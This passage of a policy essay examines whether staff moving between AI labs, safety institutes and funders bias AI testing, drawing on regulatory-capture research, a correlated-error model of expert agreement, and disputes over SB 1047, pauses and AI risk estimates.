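| Patent examiners favoured future employers | One person deciding, with little review, about firms that were hiring | Probably, for unpublished choices about testing and for private advice |
| SEC lawyers bound for specialist defence firms were tougher | Public cases, and employers who profit from knowing the SEC | Partly: labs want people who find faults they can fix, but may not want people who delay a release |
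| More bank regulators left when enforcement was strict | Binding rules that banks needed help to follow | Hardly at all to the institutes, more to officials who write or enforce state and European AI laws |
| Firms took less risk after hiring former regulators | Supervisors who could order a firm to change | Doubtful, because no American or British regulator supervises a lab's safety in that way |
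| Lobbyists lost revenue when their senator left | Access to a particular serving politician | Yes, for the labs' government relations staff, who work in the same Washington market |

The patent result is more worrying for AI because of the pay and shares that labs offer. A law firm might have paid a former examiner up to about twice their old salary, whereas a senior researcher at UK AISI could earn several times their current salary at a lab. A larger reward gives a tester more reason to please a lab, but also more reason to prove their ability, and these studies don't show which effect would grow faster.

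None of the studies here measured people who kept company shares after entering government. The SEC lawyers who came from private firms had worked for law firms and would not normally have owned shares in the companies they prosecuted, so their neutral record is little reassurance about an official who still holds shares in a lab.

Highly educated bank regulators already left sooner than their colleagues, which adds to the case against long bans on changing jobs. The lobbying studies suggest that banning only lobbying by former officials would remove much of what clients pay them for, while still letting them take their expertise to new jobs.

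The small number of leading labs also makes favouritism hard to detect. A tester who wants to join one may be lenient with all of them. Patent examiners did this to a lesser degree when they favoured firms near their eventual employer. Comparing how the tester treated different labs, as Tabakovic and Wollmann compared law firms, would then miss most of the bias.

There are also too few decisions to study. Suppose that testers favoured a future employer as strongly as the patent examiners did, so that its models passed 71.5 per cent of the time instead of 63. A researcher would need about 470 independent verdicts on the future employer's models, and another 470 on other companies' models, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Neither institute has published nearly that many. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang collected the career histories of 1,338 top federal regulators from 50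 agencies between 2000 and 2022, but AI officials would be a very small part of such a sample. The institutes could make a smaller study possible by recording which tests each person proposed or dropped and where that person worked next.

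## Whether people who move carry shared assumptions with them

The studies of patents, banks and lobbying looked for favours to a particular employer or the value of a particular contact. Shared beliefs would not show up in data of that kind. A tester who thinks the worst danger is an AI system escaping human control will look for it in every company's models, regardless of who paid her before or might hire her next, so comparing how she treats different labs would not reveal this belief.

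Critics who worry about this usually have an argument like the following in mind:

1. People in these posts hold similar views about AI risk and policy.
2. They hold those views largely because they had the same training, funders and colleagues.
3. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the views than the same agreement among unconnected people would be.

The conclusion is only that outsiders should give the consensus less weight, since a view can be correct however people came to hold it. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, because a common background weakens a group's agreement as evidence only if it led the members to make the same mistakes.

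### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that k advisers each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. At r = 0, one adviser's mistake is no guide to another's, and at r = 1 they all make the same mistake. The variance of their average estimate is

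σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent advisers the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twenty advisers at r = 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about three.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 advisers are worth | 20 advisers are worth | 100 advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
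| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nobody has measured r for people who work on AI safety, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The true value could be close to zero, which would make the critics' argument weak.

The formula shows why r matters for appointments. At r = 0.3, adding one equally reliable outsider whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise the panel's worth from about three to about four, provided the panel gave that person a quarter of the weight. Adding twenty more insiders would raise it by less than 0.2. Even an outsider whose typical error was twice as large would add 0.25. But at r = 0.1, the twenty insiders would add about 1.3 and be the better choice.

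To measure r, researchers would need questions whose answers can be checked. They could ask staff at the institutes and labs, and similar people with no ties to either, to forecast how many of a fixed set of hacking tasks next year's models will complete. They could then compare the forecasts with the results and calculate how strongly errors were correlated within each group. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked its interviewees a standard list of questions, including whether there will be a human-level AI and what the first one will look like. Such questions can show how much people agree, but nobody can check the answers yet.

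### Do people in the field think alike?

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and the risk of human extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They expected the community's ideas to keep reaching the global debate about AI because its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

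This is the fullest published description of the culture, and it supports the first premise for people at the centre of the community. But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, so they looked where its committed members gather. Someone who came to UK AISI from GCHQ may never have visited those forums. Ahmed and colleagues also did not study other communities in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether AI safety is more uniform than epidemiology or tax law, for example.

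LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, has a distinctive membership. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, 56.5 per cent of its users work in computing, 67.1 per cent are atheists, and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an action is right. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and judge whether it meets the forum's standards. The figures describe the forum's users, few of whom hold posts in government or at a funder.

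In a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on its nearest neighbour, AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk, and only the ethics papers used words for racial disparity and injustice.

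The result reflects less badly on AI safety than it first appears to, because by the study's percentages about 96 per cent of the ethics papers and 95 per cent of the safety papers were disengaged, so neither field was noticeably more closed. A paper on making image recognition more reliable also has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The scores are uncertain too. When the researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings. The study left out funding and the sociology of the two communities, which the researchers said might be the main causes of open conflict between the fields.

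Together, these studies show a common vocabulary and choice of subject, but they show much less about whether the people who moved into the institutes, labs and think tanks agree on policy.

### Kwak's account of bank regulators

The idea that a shared outlook can influence regulators as a bribe would comes largely from finance. James Kwak, a law professor, developed it to explain why American regulators loosened the rules on banks before the 2008 crisis. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over the late fees on her credit card. While the case was in court, the federal office that supervised Citibank proposed a rule classing late fees as interest, which left the bank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

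Kwak does not call this corruption. He accepts that many of the decisions fell within the range of plausible disagreement about the public interest, and respectable economists argued that lighter rules would make credit cheaper. He criticizes the usual theories for assuming that officials either pursue their own gain or act on considered beliefs, because he thinks officials also absorb beliefs without noticing. In ProMarket's summary of his account, regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially.

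Kwak's most vivid example of cultural capture is the SEC's case against Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016) describes an internal email in which the head of the team on such cases called defendants good people who had done one bad thing. James Kidney, a colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives, had warned of the risk that "we adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak says he cannot judge whether the broader case Kidney wanted would have succeeded in court.

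He also concedes that he cannot prove the general theory, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody records whose children go to school together. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Anyone who applies the idea to AI faces the same problem.

Kwak's three routes are easy to find in AI. Testers and lab staff often trained together, lab scientists have high status in the field, and some of the people in both places are friends or relatives. But bank regulators had come to accept that lightly regulated markets served the public, which suited the banks. The central belief in AI safety is that the labs' products could kill a great many people, which at best both helps and hurts the labs. Cultural capture in AI would therefore have to work through narrower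 assumptions, such as that dangerous models are acceptable if careful companies build them, or that only people with lab experience can judge them.

### Assumptions that would suit the labs

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) identifies one such assumption, that safety evaluation is the right tool but is not ready yet. The paper borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help companies avoid a law and efforts to change the law. Its examples of the second include safety evaluations, which companies present as rigorous but young science. In 2023, OpenAI told the government that it should concentrate on helping evaluation practices to mature. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic said that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". On this account, anyone who holds the assumption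 will tend to favour voluntary standards, which the companies largely write.

Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations protect no one, and the companies were right that evaluation was immature in 2024. Yew and Judge worked from company statements and did not test whether officials had accepted the companies' reasoning. Their argument is most useful as a prediction. If the assumption favours the labs, officials who came from the labs should be slower than others to support binding rules as the science improves.

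Interviews give a rough idea of which channels experts worry about. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 people from universities, government and civil society about 15 ways industry could influence American AI policy. They counted an outcome as regulatory capture only if industry influence had caused it and it harmed the public interest. Agenda-setting, which includes steering the conversation and setting default measures, came up in 15 interviews, and lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10, and cultural capture through status in seven. They offered no remedy for the three forms of cultural capture and wrote that more research was needed.

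These numbers reflect which channels 17 people chose to mention, not how often each channel works. The definition also covers only industry, so it would exclude a philanthropic funder that spread its outlook through grants, which is the critics' main complaint about Open Philanthropy.

The most direct attempt to measure influence is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,664 comments sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators through public comments alone. Companies could still have influence through private channels, including hiring,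 where there is no public record of what people said.

Researchers who study texts can also find what they set out to find. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Its sole researcher looked particularly for understandings of AI that rested on industry's view of the public interest. This method can describe such assumptions in detail, but it is poorly suited to showing that they crowded out others or that the witnesses picked them up from an employer.

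### Hiring, persuasion and dependence

People who have moved could agree because employers hire the like-minded, because colleagues persuade each other, or because careers depend on one funder. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on which of these causes produced it.

Hiring like-minded people can make their agreement uninformative, even if each of them reached their view independently. In an invented example, 200 people are qualified to advise on AI and 20 of them believe a pause would be useless. If a lab hires exactly those 20, its advisers will be unanimous although the other 180 disagree. The correlation formula does not capture this because it assumes that nobody chose the advisers for their answers. An outsider would need to know what the other 180 think to interpret the unanimity.

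Persuasion is less damaging. If 20 colleagues accept one person's argument, their agreement adds only that none of them found a flaw in it, which is weak evidence unless they looked hard. Dependence on a funder affects what people say more than what they think, so public agreement would overstate private agreement, perhaps by a lot.

| Cause | What should happen to people's views | Data that would show it |
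|---|---|---|
| Employers hire the like-minded | The views are the same before and after the job, while rejected applicants think differently | Dated writing from before the job; the views of applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| Colleagues persuade each other | The views move toward those of colleagues after the person arrives, and mostly stay there after the person leaves | The same questions before, during and after the job; teams or supervisors assigned by lot |
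| Careers depend on one funder | Public statements are more uniform than private ones, and loosen when other money appears | Signed and anonymous answers to the same questions; statements before and after a change of funder |

Only some of this evidence exists. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith had published their main views before Anthropic hired them, which fits like-minded hiring. Geoffrey Irving has admitted that lab work narrowed his idea of useful research, which fits persuasion. The collapse of FTX is a crude test of dependence. Ahmed and colleagues report that FTX's grant-maker, the Future Fund, put large sums into the field in 2022 and then dissolved, and that the community was "still going strong" afterwards. This suggests that the community's opinions did not depend on that money. But Open Philanthropy was still funding similar work, so people who lost one funder had good reason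 not to offend the other.

### Public quarrels

The first premise faces its strongest challenge from the network's own arguments, several of which took place in public and cost somebody something.

SB 1047 would have required developers of a narrow class of advanced models to meet what AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls "baseline documentation and review requirements". The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them against their employer's position. People with similar backgrounds took different positions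 on the bill, and where they worked did not determine their views either.

Pausing has divided people at least as sharply. Karnofsky doubted that one company could achieve much by stopping alone, while Carlsmith thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a Stop the AI Race protest. The protest took place in March 2026 outside the office of Anthropic, which many in the field regard as the most careful lab. The dispute extends to whether people should work at a lab at all. Carlsmith answered the objections at length before he took the job, which suggests that some of his friends disagreed with him.

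The disagreement extends to how dangerous AI is and how fast it will progress. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Two of its reviewers gave very different estimates, although they moved in the same circles. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, put the chance below 1 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, put it above 50 per cent. Also in 2021, Paul Christiano publicly debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in a sudden jump. Such wide disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the network absorbs one view.

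Some criticism of the network also comes from people close to it. Yew and Judge both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped start. Wei and colleagues list their lead author, Kevin Wei, as a RAND fellow.

### Disputing policy within a common frame

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the people who disagree share assumptions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules for the most capable models, and Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, but neither disputed that those models needed their own rules. The governor, who was outside the network, did object to singling out the largest models when he vetoed the bill, because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Supporters and opponents of a pause also agree on what its purpose would be. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo gave answers that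 differed by a factor of more than 50, but both treated the question as worth a long report.

The model above supports the critic here. The part of each error that the advisers share has variance rσ², and the part peculiar to each adviser has variance (1 − r)σ². Only the second part shows up as disagreement. If the typical error is 10 percentage points, independent advisers will spread around their average by about 10 points, and advisers with r = 0.3 by about 8.4. The second group would disagree almost as much as the first, yet the average of 20 of its members would be only about as accurate as the average of three independent advisers. Lively debate inside a group is therefore weak evidence that its members do not share a mistake.

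But the reply can become impossible to refute, because a critic can always say that the two sides of a dispute share some broader assumption. Critics should name that assumption in advance and then look for people who dissent from it. Garfinkel's estimate refutes the assumption that an AI catastrophe is likely. But few people in these posts have disputed that the possibility deserves a large share of the available money and talent, and people who did would probably have taken other jobs.

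Most criticism of these shared assumptions comes from outside AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics papers which argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack, or that attention to future threats obscures present harm. Direct attacks on the other field made up 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of the safety papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the two sides seldom engage with each other partly because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities.

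### Agreement that comes from the evidence

People may also agree because the evidence convinced them. Doctors who trained at the same schools agree that smoking causes cancer, and their shared training doesn't lead people to discount their opinion, because doctors trained elsewhere reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. A fair test of the second premise is whether people with other training, funders and colleagues come to agree once they have seen the same evidence as people in the network.

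Officials who distrusted AI safety researchers have accepted at least one of their main warnings. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, even though the administration was then fighting the company and had no wish to please AI safety researchers. Christiano was still an adviser at the department's testing office, so the decision may not have been fully independent of those researchers.

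The outsiders are divided on the larger question of whether people could lose control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. LeCun had been a junior researcher in Hinton's laboratory, and he and Bengio had worked together at Bell Labs. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could escape human control, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced. Their shared training did not make them agree, which counts against the second premise. They also disagree despite having the same evidence, which counts against the idea that the evidence settles the matter.

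How much shared assumptions weaken a finding also depends on what it claims. If a tester breaks through a model's safeguards, the flaw is real whatever led her to look for it, and anyone with access can repeat the test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, proposes that researchers document their methods and disclose their attempts to break models, so that outsiders can challenge the claims of a close-knit group. These practices would work well for correcting errors about whether a danger exists.

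It would do less to correct priorities. Sound tests for hacking and biological weapons cannot show that those dangers deserved the money more than biased hiring software did, because nobody compared them. The staff are not solely responsible for that choice. When ministers renamed UK AISI in 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Where the institutes choose for themselves, they could ask people from AI ethics, and from fields with no stake in the dispute, to help decide which dangers to test for.
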